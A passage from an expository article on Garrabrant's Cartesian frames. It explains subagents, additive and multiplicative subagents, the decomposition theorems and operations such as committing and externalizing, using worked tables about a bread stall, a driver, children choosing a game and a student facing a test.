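So we can merge duplicates in the components before looking for sub-sums or sub-tensors, and we won't lose any of them up to equivalence.

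Finally, each component is a *subagent* of every sub-sum and sub-tensor it belongs to. Roughly, this means that the component's environment consists of the larger agent's environment together with whatever else fixes the larger agent's choice. In a sub-tensor, the other member's choice is the additional part, and the recovery condition ensures that Alice's environments are the pairs (b, x). In a sub-sum, the larger agent restricts itself to the component's rows. A component of an ordinary tensor need not be a subagent of it. In the meteor example, the five-world bystander is not a subagent of U ⊗ 1, because U ⊗ 1 has no environment that leads to m.

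### One pair of frames, many teams

In the party example, Jack's and Kate's frames leave open how their votes combine. When the worlds specify only whether the party takes place, each frame has three distinct columns, and their tensor has six: "never", "both needed", "Kate decides", "Jack decides", "one is enough" and "always".

Of the 64 sets of columns, 40 are sub-tensors. The columns "both needed" and "one is enough" together contain all three of Jack's columns and all three of Kate's. If we keep these two, we can keep or remove each of the other four, which gives 16 sets. Another 20 sets contain exactly one of the two, ten for each. The last four contain neither, and they must include both "Jack decides" and "Kate decides".

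No single column is enough, but four of the sub-tensors have only two.

| Columns kept | A situation that fits | Can Jack and Kate guarantee a party? | Can they guarantee no party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| both needed, one is enough | Luke also votes, and the majority wins | yes | yes |
| Jack decides, Kate decides | a coin toss makes one of them dictator | yes | yes |
| both needed, always | both must agree, unless the landlord insists on a party | yes | no |
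| one is enough, never | one vote suffices, unless the landlord forbids parties | no | yes |

With all six columns, as in the voting system where a coin flip may make Luke dictator, they can guarantee neither. In each of these situations, Jack's and Kate's frames are the same as before, up to equivalence.

The two component frames don't determine the team, so whoever builds the model has to choose the columns based on the voting rule, who else can affect the result, and who sees whose move. More detailed worlds make this choice unnecessary in the vote and the Earth game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. There, the only way to get from the sum to Alice's frame is to delete the columns in which Bob responds to a move he can't see.

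## Additive and multiplicative subagents

Garrabrant uses the word *subagent* for two relationships. A football player is a subagent of the team, and a person who has promised to carry an umbrella is a subagent of their earlier self, who had more options. Garrabrant argues that we should think of these relationships primarily as one concept, although they seem quite different, partly because one short definition covers both. Two narrower relations, the *additive* and the *multiplicative* subagent, distinguish them.

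### A player inside a team

Suppose Ann and Ben sell bread at a market. Ann brings 2 or 4 loaves, and Ben brings 10 or 30. They sell all of them on a dry day and half of them on a wet day. The worlds are the numbers of loaves sold.

| stall | dry | wet |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann 2, Ben 10** | 12 | 6 |
| **Ann 2, Ben 30** | 32 | 16 |
| **Ann 4, Ben 10** | 14 | 7 |
| **Ann 4, Ben 30** | 34 | 17 |

Ann's choice alone doesn't determine the row, so we can describe her position in two stages. In the first, she and Ben settle what the stall does. This first stage is also a Cartesian frame, which we call M, but its cells contain the stall's options instead of numbers of loaves.

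| M | Ben brings 10 | Ben brings 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann brings 2** | 2 and 10 | 2 and 30 |
| **Ann brings 4** | 4 and 10 | 4 and 30 |

In the second stage, the stall's table gives the number of loaves sold for the stall's option and the weather. If we combine the two stages, Ann's environment consists of Ben's choice and the weather.

| Ann | Ben 10, dry | Ben 10, wet | Ben 30, dry | Ben 30, wet |
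|---|---|---|---|---|
| **brings 2** | 12 | 6 | 32 | 16 |
| **brings 4** | 14 | 7 | 34 | 17 |

M is a close-up of Ann inside the stall, and the last table shows her facing everything outside herself.

The general definition follows the same two stages. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over the same worlds, where D is the larger agent's frame. Let M = (P, K, ⋄) be a frame whose cells contain options of D, so that p ⋄ k is in B. Then D∘(M) is the frame (P, K × F, •), where

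p • (k, f) = (p ⋄ k) ⋆ f.

C is a *subagent* of D, written C ◁ D, if C ≃ D∘(M) for some such M. For a football player, P contains the player's choices, K contains what the rest of the team might do, and F contains what the team faces, such as the opponents and the referee. The player's environment is K × F, which combines the rest of the team with the team's environment.

A promise also fits the definition. K then has a single element, because no one else influences what the larger agent does. M picks out the options the promise still allows, and K × F is F with an extra label, so the environment stays the same.

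This is the *currying* definition, named after the technique in mathematics and programming of giving a function its arguments one at a time.

### Two shorter definitions

The other two definitions are less intuitive but easier to use in proofs. Under the *covering* definition, C ◁ D if, for every environment e of C, there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D and an environment f of D such that h(f) = e. The morphism can depend on e.

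Ann's frame has two morphisms to the stall, one for each thing Ben might do. The morphism for "Ben brings 10" sends each of Ann's options to the row that adds Ben's 10 loaves, and sends "dry" and "wet" to her two columns in which Ben brings 10. The morphism for "Ben brings 30" sends "dry" and "wet" to her other two columns, so the two morphisms together cover all four.

The *categorical* definition requires every morphism from C to ⊥ to factor through D, meaning that it equals a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥. This is equivalent to the covering definition. As we saw with the internal hom, the morphisms from a frame to ⊥ correspond to its environments. Composing a morphism (g, h) from C to D with the morphism for an environment f of D gives the morphism for h(f). So the morphism for an environment e of C factors through D exactly when e = h(f) for some (g, h) and f.

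In the newsletter's summary of the series, Rohin Shah explained only the two special cases because he found the general definition too unintuitive. The equivalence with the currying definition makes the general definition easier to understand, because it connects the morphisms to teammates.

Suppose first that C = D∘(M). Each column k of M gives a morphism from C to D, which sends an option p to p ⋄ k and an environment f to (k, f). This satisfies the morphism condition because both sides are (p ⋄ k) ⋆ f. Every environment of C is a pair (k, f), and the morphism for k reaches it. If C is only equivalent to D∘(M), we compose these morphisms with the equivalence. For an environment e of C, the composite morphism may reach a duplicate of e instead of e, but we can redirect it to e because duplicates contain the same worlds.

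For the converse, suppose the morphisms from C to D cover every environment of C. Let M have C's options as its rows and all the morphisms from C to D as its columns, with g(a) in the cell for a and (g, h). Each column of D∘(M) is a morphism (g, h) paired with an environment f of D. Its world in row a is g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f), so the column is a copy of the column h(f) of C. Every column of C appears by assumption, so D∘(M) is C with some columns repeated.

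### How the relation behaves

Every frame is a subagent of itself, because the identity morphism covers all its environments. The relation is also transitive. If C ◁ D and D ◁ G, then for every environment e of C, some morphism from C to D sends an environment f of D to e, and some morphism from D to G sends an environment k of G to f. The composite of these morphisms sends k to e.

Equivalent frames are subagents of each other. If C ≃ D, let M be the one-column frame that maps each of D's options to itself. Then D∘(M) is D up to relabelling, so C ≃ D∘(M). Replacing either frame by an equivalent one therefore never changes whether C ◁ D. If C ◁ D, C′ ≃ C and D′ ≃ D, then C′ ◁ C ◁ D ◁ D′, so C′ ◁ D′ by transitivity.

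If C has at least one environment and C ◁ D, there is a morphism from C to D, so D's agent can ensure everything that C's agent can. But a morphism is not enough to make C a subagent of D. For example, there is a morphism from the driver who doesn't know how busy the town is to the one who has heard on the radio that it is quiet. The uninformed driver is not a subagent of the informed one, because no such morphism maps any of the informed driver's environments to "busy". The covering condition excludes cases like this, where D's agent is stronger only because something can no longer happen.

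The bystander frame for {ur, us, nr} also has a morphism to U without being a subagent of U. The morphism exists because the umbrella agent in U can ensure that set by taking the umbrella. The bystander is not a subagent because one of its environments leads to nr, and no row of U that lies entirely inside the set contains nr.

⊤ is a subagent of every frame, since it has no environments to cover. Every frame is a subagent of ⊥, because ⊥'s agent picks the world and can be split into any agent and that agent's whole environment. More generally, C is a subagent of ⊥_S exactly when every world in C's table is in S.

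### Fewer options or less refined options

C is an *additive subagent* of D, written C ◁₊ D, if deleting rows from D's table can turn it into C's, up to equivalence. Under the *committing* definition, this means that D is equivalent to some table (Y, Z, •), where Y is the set of options and Z is the set of environments, and C is equivalent to the table (X, Z, ⋄) formed by keeping only the rows in some subset X of Y.

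The 2021 paper *Cartesian Frames* illustrates this with a driver who can take the seaside route, the highway or a newly discovered country road. The worlds are numbers that measure how much the driver likes the result. The seaside route is slow in rain and has a good view only in sunshine.

| driver | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **country road** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

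If the driver commits to avoiding the country road, the first two rows remain. In the definition, Z is the weather, Y contains all three roads, and X contains the seaside route and the highway. The driver can guarantee a 6 without this commitment, but no more than a 5 with it.

C is a *multiplicative subagent* of D, written C ◁× D, if we can split the larger agent's choice into two parts, x and y, so that C's agent chooses only x. Let x, y and z range over sets X, Y and Z, and let a function f give the resulting world f(x, y, z). The definition requires that

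D ≃ (X × Y, Z, •) and C ≃ (X, Y × Z, ⋄),

with f(x, y, z) in the cell for (x, y) and z of the first table, and in the cell for x and (y, z) of the second. This is the *externalizing* definition, because going from D to C moves the choice in Y out of the agent and into the environment.

For the bread stall, X = {2, 4} contains Ann's options, Y = {10, 30} contains Ben's, and Z contains the weather. The function f gives x + y on a dry day and half of that on a wet day, so f(4, 10, wet) = 7. In the stall's table, this 7 is in the row "Ann 4, Ben 10" and the column "wet". In Ann's table, it is in the row "brings 4" and the column "Ben 10, wet". The two tables contain the same eight numbers, but Ann's table treats Ben's choice as part of the environment.

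The committed driver has fewer options than the full driver, but each remaining option is a complete choice of road. Ann's options, by contrast, are *less refined* than the stall's. "Bring 4 loaves" leaves open how many loaves Ben brings, so it corresponds to two rows of the stall's table rather than to a single option.

Neither example belongs to both kinds. Ann is not an additive subagent of the stall, because she faces four distinct columns, while the stall faces only two and no commitment can add more. The committed driver is not a multiplicative subagent of the full driver, because a multiplicative subagent's table contains the same worlds as the larger agent's, and the committed driver's table no longer contains the 6.

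A frame can be both an additive and a multiplicative subagent of another. In the coin game, a player who commits to heads has one row left, containing "match" and "mismatch". This one-row frame is the onlooker's frame, and it is an additive subagent of the player's. It is also a multiplicative subagent, because a team of the player and an onlooker who contributes nothing has the same frame as the player alone.

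A team member can also have more options than the team. Suppose Alice and Bob are choosing a dessert, and Alice is in charge. She can choose cake, choose pie, or leave the decision to Bob.

| Alice | Bob would pick cake | Bob would pick pie |
|---|---|---|
| **cake** | cake | cake |
| **pie** | pie | pie |
| **leave it to Bob** | cake | pie |

Alice and Bob together pick cake or pie, so after merging duplicates, the team's frame has two options and one environment. Alice is a multiplicative subagent of this team. The team is also an additive subagent of Alice, because if she commits to not leaving the choice to Bob, the columns for her two remaining options are identical, and merging those columns gives the team's frame. Each is a subagent of the other, although their frames are not equivalent. So the relation doesn't rank agents by size, and "larger agent" is only a convenient term.

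### Brothers, sisters and the other forms

If D is equivalent to a sub-sum of C and some frame C′, then C′ is a *brother* to C in D. For example, the driver committed to the country road is a brother to the driver committed to avoiding it. If D is equivalent to a sub-tensor of C and C′, then C′ is a *sister* to C in D, as Ben is to Ann.

*Cartesian Frames Definitions* lists these and several other forms of the two relations, which all turn out to be equivalent.

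| Form | C is an additive subagent of D if … | C is a multiplicative subagent of D if … |
|---|---|---|
| **Sub-sum or sub-tensor** | D is equivalent to a sub-sum of C and some other frame | D is equivalent to a sub-tensor of C and some other frame |
| **Brother or sister** | C has a brother in D | C has a sister in D |
| **Committing or externalizing** | both have the same environments, and C has a subset of D's options | part of D's choice moves into the environment |
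| **Currying** | C ≃ D∘(M), where M has one environment | C ≃ D∘(M), where every option of D appears in M |
| **Categorical** | a single morphism from C to D works for every morphism from C to ⊥, up to duplicates | every morphism from C to ⊥ factors through D, and every morphism from 1 to D factors through C |

The brother and sister forms are only other names for the forms above them. To connect the sub-sum and committing forms, suppose first that D is equivalent to a sub-sum of C and C′. By the definition of a sub-sum, deleting the rows of C′ leaves a table equivalent to C, so a commitment leaves C.

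Conversely, suppose C ≃ (X, Z, ⋄) and D ≃ (Y, Z, •), with X a subset of Y. The brother is the agent that commits to choosing an option in Y outside X, with the same environments Z. The sum of (X, Z, ⋄) and this brother has all the options in Y, and its columns are pairs (z₀, z₁) of environments. Keeping only the pairs (z, z) leaves (Y, Z, •), which is equivalent to D. Deleting either agent's rows from this frame recovers the other agent's frame, so it is a sub-sum.

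We recovered Alice's frame in the prisoner's dilemma the same way, from her two commitments. In the driver's case, we don't need to delete anything. The sum has nine columns, but the country road gives 6 in all of them, so they merge into the original three.

A similar argument connects the sub-tensor form with the externalizing form. If D is equivalent to a sub-tensor of C and C′, then by the definition of a sub-tensor, moving the options of C′ into the columns gives a table equivalent to C. This satisfies the externalizing definition, with the options of C′ as Y.

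Conversely, suppose we have X, Y, Z and f as in the externalizing definition. Let one team member have the frame (X, Y × Z) and the other the frame (Y, X × Z), both with worlds given by f. Each z in Z gives an environment of their tensor, namely the pair of functions that sends x to (x, z) and y to (y, z). The functions agree because both lead to the world f(x, y, z). We keep only these columns. The remaining table is (X × Y, Z), which is equivalent to D, and moving one member's choices into the columns gives back the other member's frame. (If neither member has any options, different z give the same pair of functions. The result holds in that case too, but it needs a separate check.)

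The currying forms come from an observation in Garrabrant's *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors* (2020). When a component of a sub-sum is a subagent, the frame M that shows it has one column, and when a component of a sub-tensor is a subagent, every option of the larger agent appears in M. If M has one column, it is a function from C's options to D's, and its image is the set of options the commitment allows. For the multiplicative form, let X and Y be the rows and columns of M, and let Z be the environments of D. Each pair (x, y) stands for the option of D in row x and column y of M. Since every option of D appears in some cell, (X × Y, Z) is D with some rows repeated.

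The categorical definition of an additive subagent is almost the same as the general definition of a subagent, but with the order of two phrases reversed. In general, a subagent has a suitable morphism for every environment, which can differ between environments, but an additive subagent has one morphism that is suitable for every environment. The committed driver needs only the morphism that sends each road and each kind of weather to itself, while Ann needs two morphisms because Ben has two options.

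The standard notion of a part in category theory is a *subobject*. For tables without duplicates, a frame is a subobject of D exactly when it is an additive subagent of D. The standard notion therefore covers promises but not team members like Ann, and the wider definition is there to include them.

### The environment's side of the relation

The dual of a frame swaps its agent and environment, so we can also ask whether one environment is part of another. C is a *sub-environment* of D, written C ◁\* D, if D\* ◁ C\*, meaning that the environment of D is a subagent of the environment of C. Ann's frame is a sub-environment of the stall's, because Ann faces Ben and the weather, while the stall faces only the weather.

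It follows from the covering definition that C ◁\* D exactly when, for every option b of D, some morphism (g, h) from C to D and some option a of C satisfy g(a) = b. So C is a subagent of D if the morphisms from C to D reach every environment of C, and a sub-environment of D if they reach every option of D.

C is a multiplicative subagent of D exactly when it meets both conditions:

C ◁× D if and only if C ◁ D and C ◁\* D.

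Suppose C is a multiplicative subagent of D. We may take C to be (X, Y × Z) and D to be (X × Y, Z), with both evaluations given by the same function f(x, y, z). Each y in Y gives a morphism from C to D that sends x to (x, y) and z to (y, z). This is a morphism because evaluating x with (y, z) in C and (x, y) with z in D both give f(x, y, z). As y ranges over Y, these morphisms reach every environment (y, z) of C and every option (x, y) of D.

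For the converse, suppose the morphisms from C to D reach every environment of C and every option of D. Let X be the options of C, let Z be the environments of D, and let Y be the set of all morphisms from C to D. Define

f(a, (g, h), z) = a · h(z) = g(a) ⋆ z.

In the frame (X, Y × Z), the column for (g, h) and z is a copy of column h(z) of C. Every column of C appears, so this frame is equivalent to C. In the frame (X × Y, Z), the row for a and (g, h) is a copy of row g(a) of D. Every row of D appears, so this frame is equivalent to D. These equivalences are the two conditions in the externalizing definition, which completes the proof.

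The proof also constructs a sister for C, the internal hom C ⊸ D, which is D with a C-shaped hole in it. For Ann, this sister has two options, which are Ben's. Sisters are not unique. When the worlds specify only whether there is a party, Kate and the internal hom are both sisters to Jack in Jack and Kate's team, and the internal hom has more options than Kate. The internal hom is always the strongest sister, by the earlier result about the strongest teammate.

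Both conditions in the theorem are transitive, so the multiplicative relation is too. The theorem also shows that the relation has the same form from the environment's side. Transposing both tables in the externalizing definition gives (Z, X × Y) for D\* and (Z × Y, X) for C\*, which is the same pattern with X and Z exchanged. Just as Ann is a member of the team of Ann and Ben, the weather is a member of the team of Ben and the weather.

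Commitments lack this symmetry. Transposing the frames (X, Z) and (Y, Z) in the committing definition gives (Z, X) and (Z, Y), which have the same options but different environments. The driver's promise leaves the possible kinds of weather unchanged but removes a road from the weather's environment. The promise also fails the test for a sub-environment. To reach the country road, a morphism would have to send one of the committed driver's roads to it, and the row for that committed driver's road would need to contain a 6.

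The counterpart of an agent's commitment is a change in which the environment loses some of its options. This happens when the driver hears that the town is quiet, so the uninformed driver's frame is an *additive sub-environment* of the informed driver's. Making a promise and learning a fact therefore correspond to two separate relations between frames, while moving a teammate across the boundary corresponds to a single relation that we can describe from either side.

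### Departments, groups and promises

The main example of nested agents in *Cartesian Frames* is a corporation. It can be described as a single agent or, at lower levels, as departments such as sales and finance, and as individual people such as a chief executive, a janitor and a personal assistant. The sales department is a subagent of the corporation. An assistant who works in sales might be a subagent of that department but not of finance. Because the subagent relation is transitive, an assistant who is a subagent of sales is also a subagent of the corporation.

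Whether the assistant is a subagent of finance depends on how much detail the worlds include. Equivalent frames are subagents of each other. When the worlds specify only whether there is a party, Jack and Kate have the same table, so Jack is a subagent of Kate even though he is not part of her. Likewise, if the worlds specified only the corporation's profit, two unrelated departments with the same influence on it would be subagents of each other. The subagent relation can match the organisation chart only if the worlds specify who did what.

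The 2021 paper is also meant to help answer the old question of whether rational people can form an irrational group and irrational people a rational one. Some philosophers have studied this by asking whether ways of learning that work for individuals also work in groups. They count a group as rational if all its members succeed, and in their approach the group has no actions of its own. A frame gives the group its own options, so one could judge the group by the same standard as its members, such as whether it maximizes expected utility.

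In social choice theory, a group and its members rank the same alternatives, and Arrow's theorem shows that no method meeting certain reasonable conditions can always combine the preferences of rational members into a rational group preference. In the theory of frames, by contrast, the stall chooses among four options that neither Ann nor Ben has. The comparison of group and individual rationality is still only planned. Frames contain no probabilities, so the theory can't yet express whether an agent maximizes expected utility. The paper lists adding probabilities as future work.

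A team in this theory also doesn't need a common aim. If Ann wanted to sell every loaf and Ben hoped to take some home, the stall's table would be the same. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a test that does involve aims, in which a group counts as one agent if we can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their own country would pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and checked how well a model with one set of goals per country predicted the new pollution levels.

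Compared with a baseline that predicted no change, the model reduced error by 95.0% when voters paid for the effect of their votes on others, and by 88.6% when the median vote won. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the model's error was 9.3% larger than the baseline's. By this test, the countries with a random dictator are poor candidates for single agents. In the theory of frames, the citizens are multiplicative subagents of their country under all three rules, with the random draw as part of the environment. A frame describes what a group could do together, while the test by Jørgensen and colleagues checks whether the group behaves as if it had a goal.

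*Cartesian Frames* applies the additive relation to one person at two times, just as it does to two different agents. The person after a commitment is a subagent of the person before it. This captures what a person gives up by committing, since the later person has fewer options and can't guarantee anything new, but not why people make commitments. In the ultimatum game, a responder might commit to refusing an offer of 3 in the hope that the proposer will offer 6. The responder's table loses the rows that accept 3, but it keeps both offers as columns and doesn't show that the better offer has become more likely.

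## Splitting every subagent relation into a commitment and a team membership

Every subagent relation splits into two steps, a commitment and a team membership. Garrabrant illustrates this theorem with a group of children who are deciding whether to play baseball or football against another group. They choose football, and Alice is one of the players. Alice the footballer is a subagent of the group as it was before the decision. The group made a commitment by giving up baseball, and Alice is one member of the resulting football team.

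To keep the table small, suppose the group is just Alice and Bob. Each of them attacks or defends at football, and there is only one way to play baseball. The rivals are strong or weak. For example, ad₁ is the world where Alice attacks, Bob defends and the rivals are strong.

| group | strong rivals | weak rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **baseball** | b₁ | b₂ |
| **football, both attack** | aa₁ | aa₂ |
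| **football, only Alice attacks** | ad₁ | ad₂ |
| **football, only Bob attacks** | da₁ | da₂ |
| **football, both defend** | dd₁ | dd₂ |

| Alice the footballer | Bob attacks, strong | Bob attacks, weak | Bob defends, strong | Bob defends, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **attack** | aa₁ | aa₂ | ad₁ | ad₂ |
| **defend** | da₁ | da₂ | dd₁ | dd₂ |

Alice is not an additive subagent of the group, because she faces four distinct columns and the group faces only two. She is not a multiplicative subagent of the group either, because the baseball worlds are missing from her table. But if we delete the baseball row from the group's table, we get the football team, which is an additive subagent of the group. Alice is a multiplicative subagent of the team.

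If the children had chosen baseball, Alice would have had different options and a different environment, so Alice the baseball player needs her own frame.

### The first decomposition theorem

For any frames C₀ and C₁,

C₀ ◁ C₁ if and only if there is a frame C₂ such that C₀ ◁× C₂ ◁₊ C₁.

The construction restricts the larger agent to the options that the smaller one can take part in. Let C₁ = (B, F, ⋆), and suppose C₀ is a subagent of C₁. By the currying definition, there is a frame M = (P, K, ⋄) whose cells contain options of C₁, such that C₀ ≃ C₁∘(M).

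Let B′ be the set of options that appear in M, and let C₂ be C₁ with only the rows in B′. Then C₂ ◁₊ C₁, because C₂ is what remains of C₁ after its agent commits to B′.

Every cell of M contains an option of C₂, so we can also combine M with C₂. C₂∘(M) and C₁∘(M) are the same table, since both have the world (p ⋄ k) ⋆ f in the cell for p and (k, f). So C₀ ≃ C₂∘(M). Every option of C₂ appears in M, which is the condition for a multiplicative subagent, so C₀ ◁× C₂.

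Conversely, C₀ ◁× C₂ ◁₊ C₁ implies C₀ ◁ C₁, because additive and multiplicative subagents are both subagents and the subagent relation is transitive.

We can also think of M as a function from the smaller agent's options to the larger agent's, except that the result may depend on things the smaller agent doesn't control. The proof splits this function into a map onto B′, the set of options that M reaches, and a map that places B′ among all the options of C₁. Only the first map involves anyone else's choices.

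More than one C₂ can be suitable. In the coin game, where a player puts down a coin and an onlooker watches, the onlooker is a subagent of the player. C₂ can be either the player after committing to heads or the player with no commitment, since the onlooker is a multiplicative subagent of both.

*Cartesian Frames* presents the theorem as a way to clarify any subagent relation by expressing it in terms of two more familiar ones. Garrabrant also cautions that the split, which feels natural for the children, may be less natural elsewhere. Suppose a driver knows the seaside route, the highway and the country road, but has a satnav with only the first two on its map. Before knowing which road the satnav will suggest, the driver decides either to take that road or to take the other one on the map. This driver is a subagent of a driver who can pick any of the three roads. According to the theorem,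 we can get from the freer driver to this one by a commitment to avoid the country road, followed by membership of a team. But the driver has made no promise about the country road, and the other member of the team is the satnav. The theorem guarantees that suitable tables exist, whether or not anyone made a promise or joined a team.

### Joining the team before making the commitment

In the theorem, the larger agent first makes a commitment, and then we single out one member of the team that remains. We can almost always do this in the opposite order too, and find a frame C₃ such that

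C₀ ◁₊ C₃ ◁× C₁.

Here the smaller agent is a member of the whole, uncommitted team who has given up some options of their own.

To construct C₃, we start with M again and give the smaller agent one extra option, d, which means "let the others decide everything". The others need a decision ready in case the agent picks d, so we replace each column k of M with columns (k, b), one for each option b of C₁. In column (k, b), the row for an old option p still contains p ⋄ k, and the row for d contains b. We call this new frame N and define C₃ = C₁∘(N).

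Every option of C₁ appears in row d of N, so C₃ is a multiplicative subagent of C₁. If the agent of C₃ commits to not choosing d, the remaining cells contain the worlds (p ⋄ k) ⋆ f, which don't depend on b. The remaining table is therefore C₁∘(M) with each column repeated once for every b. Merging the duplicate columns gives C₀ up to equivalence, so C₀ is an additive subagent of C₃.

For Alice, this construction gives three rows and 20 columns, one for each combination of Bob's position, the group's five options and the two kinds of rivals. A smaller version of N works here, because baseball is the only option missing from M:

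| N for Alice | Bob attacks | Bob defends |
|---|---|---|
| **attack** | football, both attack | football, only Alice attacks |
| **defend** | football, only Bob attacks | football, both defend |
| **let Bob decide** | baseball | baseball |

All five of the group's options appear, so this Alice is a member of the undecided group. If she gives up "let Bob decide", she becomes Alice the footballer.

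The mathematics is valid, but the Alice with three options can now make the group play football on her own, by attacking or defending. In the original story the group chose the game, and no single child needed that power, so the order in the theorem fits the children better.

The opposite order can fail when some of the sets are empty. The construction works only if M has at least one column, since otherwise N has no columns and row d is empty. C₁ must also have at least one option, since we copy each column once for every option of C₁.

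For example, ⊤, which has one option and no environments, is a subagent of the umbrella agent U, but the opposite order fails. It would require some C₃ that is a member of a team equivalent to U and becomes ⊤ after a commitment. A commitment doesn't change the environments, so C₃ would have none. But C₃'s environments are the pairs of a teammate's choice and an environment of the team, and at least one such pair exists because U has both options and environments. The original order still works. Deleting all of U's options gives C₂ = 0, and ⊤ is a member of that team because its teammate has no options.

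In general, the opposite order fails exactly when C₀ has no environments and C₁ has at least one option and at least one environment. To see that nothing else goes wrong, we can check the remaining cases:

- If C₀ has an environment and C₁ has an option, M must have a column, and the construction works.
- If C₁ has no options, every option of C₁ trivially appears in M. C₀ is then already a multiplicative subagent of C₁, and we can take C₃ to be C₀.
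- If C₁ has options but no environments, C₀ has no environments either, and we can take C₃ to be ⊤.

### The second decomposition theorem

A subagent relation needs enough morphisms from C₀ to C₁ to cover all of C₀'s environments. The second theorem concerns a single morphism, and it also has two steps. There is a morphism from C₀ to C₁ if and only if there is a frame C₂ such that

C₀ ◁\*₊ C₂ ◁₊ C₁.

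The left-hand relation means C₀ is an additive sub-environment of C₂, so we can get C₂ by deleting columns from C₀. The right-hand relation means we can get C₁ by adding rows to C₂. So a morphism exists exactly when we can turn C₀ into C₁ by ruling out environments and then adding options, up to equivalence.

For the proof, let C₀ = (A, E, ·) and C₁ = (B, F, ⋆), and let (g, h) be a morphism from C₀ to C₁. We take C₂ to be the interface table, with rows A and columns F, in which the agent of C₀ plays in the situation of C₁. Its cells contain

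a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f.

The left side of this equation shows that column f of C₂ is a copy of column h(f) of C₀. So C₂ consists of the columns of C₀ that h reaches, some perhaps repeated. The right side shows that row a of C₂ is a copy of row g(a) of C₁. So C₂ also consists of the rows of C₁ that g reaches, again with possible repeats. Merging the duplicates gives both relations.

Conversely, as with the driver, there is a morphism from a table to any table we get by deleting columns or adding rows. Composing the morphisms for each step gives a morphism from C₀ to C₁.

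Alice the footballer has a morphism to the group for the case where Bob attacks. It sends "attack" to "football, both attack" and "defend" to "football, only Bob attacks". In this case C₂ is a small table:

| | strong rivals | weak rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **attack** | aa₁ | aa₂ |
| **defend** | da₁ | da₂ |

We can read this frame as Alice's frame after Bob has promised to attack, or as the group's frame after the group has promised to play football with Bob attacking. This morphism does not cover the columns in which Bob defends. Alice is a subagent of the group because a second morphism, for the case where Bob defends, covers those columns.

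We can also add the options first and rule out environments afterwards, as long as W contains at least one world. We make a table whose rows are the options of both frames and whose columns are their environments. The two frames and the morphism determine every cell except those that combine an option of C₁ with an environment of C₀, which we can fill with any worlds. Up to equivalence, deleting C₁'s rows leaves C₀, and deleting C₀'s columns leaves C₁. Ruling out environments first is tidier because we don't have to invent what a new option would do in an environment we are about to delete.

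### Two ways to be stronger

As we saw with the driver, a morphism can lead to an agent that faces fewer environments or has more options. By the second theorem, every morphism combines these two kinds of strength.

*Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* illustrates both with a student who has a test coming up. If she doesn't study, she gets a C+. If she stays up late to study, she may oversleep and get a bad grade; otherwise, her grade depends on whether her teacher is typical or unusually demanding. Yesterday she could also have planned to copy another student's answers, which would have guaranteed her an A+, but she decided not to cheat. In the table, o, t and d stand for three other grades.

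| student | oversleeps | typical teacher | demanding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **study** | o | t | d |
| **don't study** | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| **copy** | A+ | A+ | A+ |

The full table is yesterday's frame, and today's frame has only its first two rows. If the student learns today that her teacher is demanding, the column "typical teacher" also disappears, leaving two rows and two columns.

There is a morphism from today's frame to yesterday's, which only adds an option, and another from today's frame to the informed student's, which only rules out an environment. So yesterday's student and the informed student are both at least as strong as today's student.

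We can't rank yesterday's student and the informed student against each other. Of the two, only yesterday's student can guarantee an A+, and only the informed student can guarantee, by studying, that her grade is o or d. A morphism would preserve every guarantee, so there is none in either direction. A student who knows that the teacher is demanding and is still willing to copy is at least as strong as both. Her frame has all three rows and two columns, and we get it from today's frame by using both steps.

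The deleted rows and columns are easy to spot here because the tables are small and share their labels. Two large frames chosen at random usually have no morphism between them. Garrabrant knew of no efficient general method for checking whether a morphism exists, and conjectured that the problem might be NP-complete. If it is, no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP.

One frame can be stronger than another in one sense and weaker in the other. In the handshake example, the large frame lets each person hold out a hand, and the small frame's only cell is "no handshake". There are morphisms in both directions between them, but they are not equivalent. The second theorem explains how this is possible.

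To get from the large frame to the small one, we rule out the environment in which the other person holds out a hand. Both of the agent's options then lead to "no handshake", so the two rows merge. To get from the small frame to the large one, we first split its only column into two identical columns, which gives an equivalent frame. We then add the option of holding out a hand, which leads to "no handshake" in one column and "handshake" in the other, so the columns are no longer identical.

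The small frame therefore results from either a promise by the other person or a commitment by the agent. Compared with the large frame's agent, the promise makes the agent stronger because it leaves fewer environments, while the commitment makes the agent weaker because it leaves fewer options. The two frames have the same ensurable sets, since both agents can prevent a handshake but neither can guarantee one.

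The subagent relation does distinguish the two frames. The commitment makes the small frame an additive subagent of the large one. The large frame is not a subagent of the small one, because no morphism from the large frame to the small one covers the environment in which the other person holds out a hand. A handshake is a possible outcome in that environment but not in the small frame.

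## Committing, assuming, externalizing and internalizing

The subagent relations compare two existing frames. Garrabrant also defines operations that build one frame from another. *Committing* deletes some of the agent's options, and *assuming* deletes some of its environments. *Externalizing* moves part of the agent's choice into the environment, and *internalizing* moves part of what the environment determines into the agent. Each of the four has a counterpart that deletes or moves the remaining part instead, so there are eight operations.

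### Choosing one element from each part

To move half of a choice, we first have to divide the choice in two. A *partition* of a set A sorts its elements into non-empty parts, with each element in exactly one part. We can then choose an element of A in two steps, by first choosing a part and then choosing an element of that part.

If someone else takes the first step, whoever takes the second needs an answer ready for every part. For a partition B of A, the set A/B contains all these complete answers. Its elements are the functions q that send each part b in B to an element q(b) of b. The number of such functions is the product of the sizes of the parts, so 20 options in ten pairs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. (For infinite partitions, the axiom of choice guarantees that at least one exists.)

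Let C = (A, E, ·) be a frame. Let X be a subset of A and Y a subset of E, and let B be a partition of A and F a partition of E.

| Operation | Options | Environments | What changes | Resulting relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commit_X(C)** | X | E | the agent gives up everything outside X | additive subagent of C |
| **Commit_∖X(C)** | A∖X | E | the agent gives up X | additive subagent of C |
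| **Assume_Y(C)** | A | Y | the environments outside Y disappear | C is an additive sub-environment of it |
| **Assume_∖Y(C)** | A | E∖Y | the environments in Y disappear | C is an additive sub-environment of it |
| **External_B(C)** | A/B | B × E | the choice of a part moves to the environment | multiplicative subagent of C |
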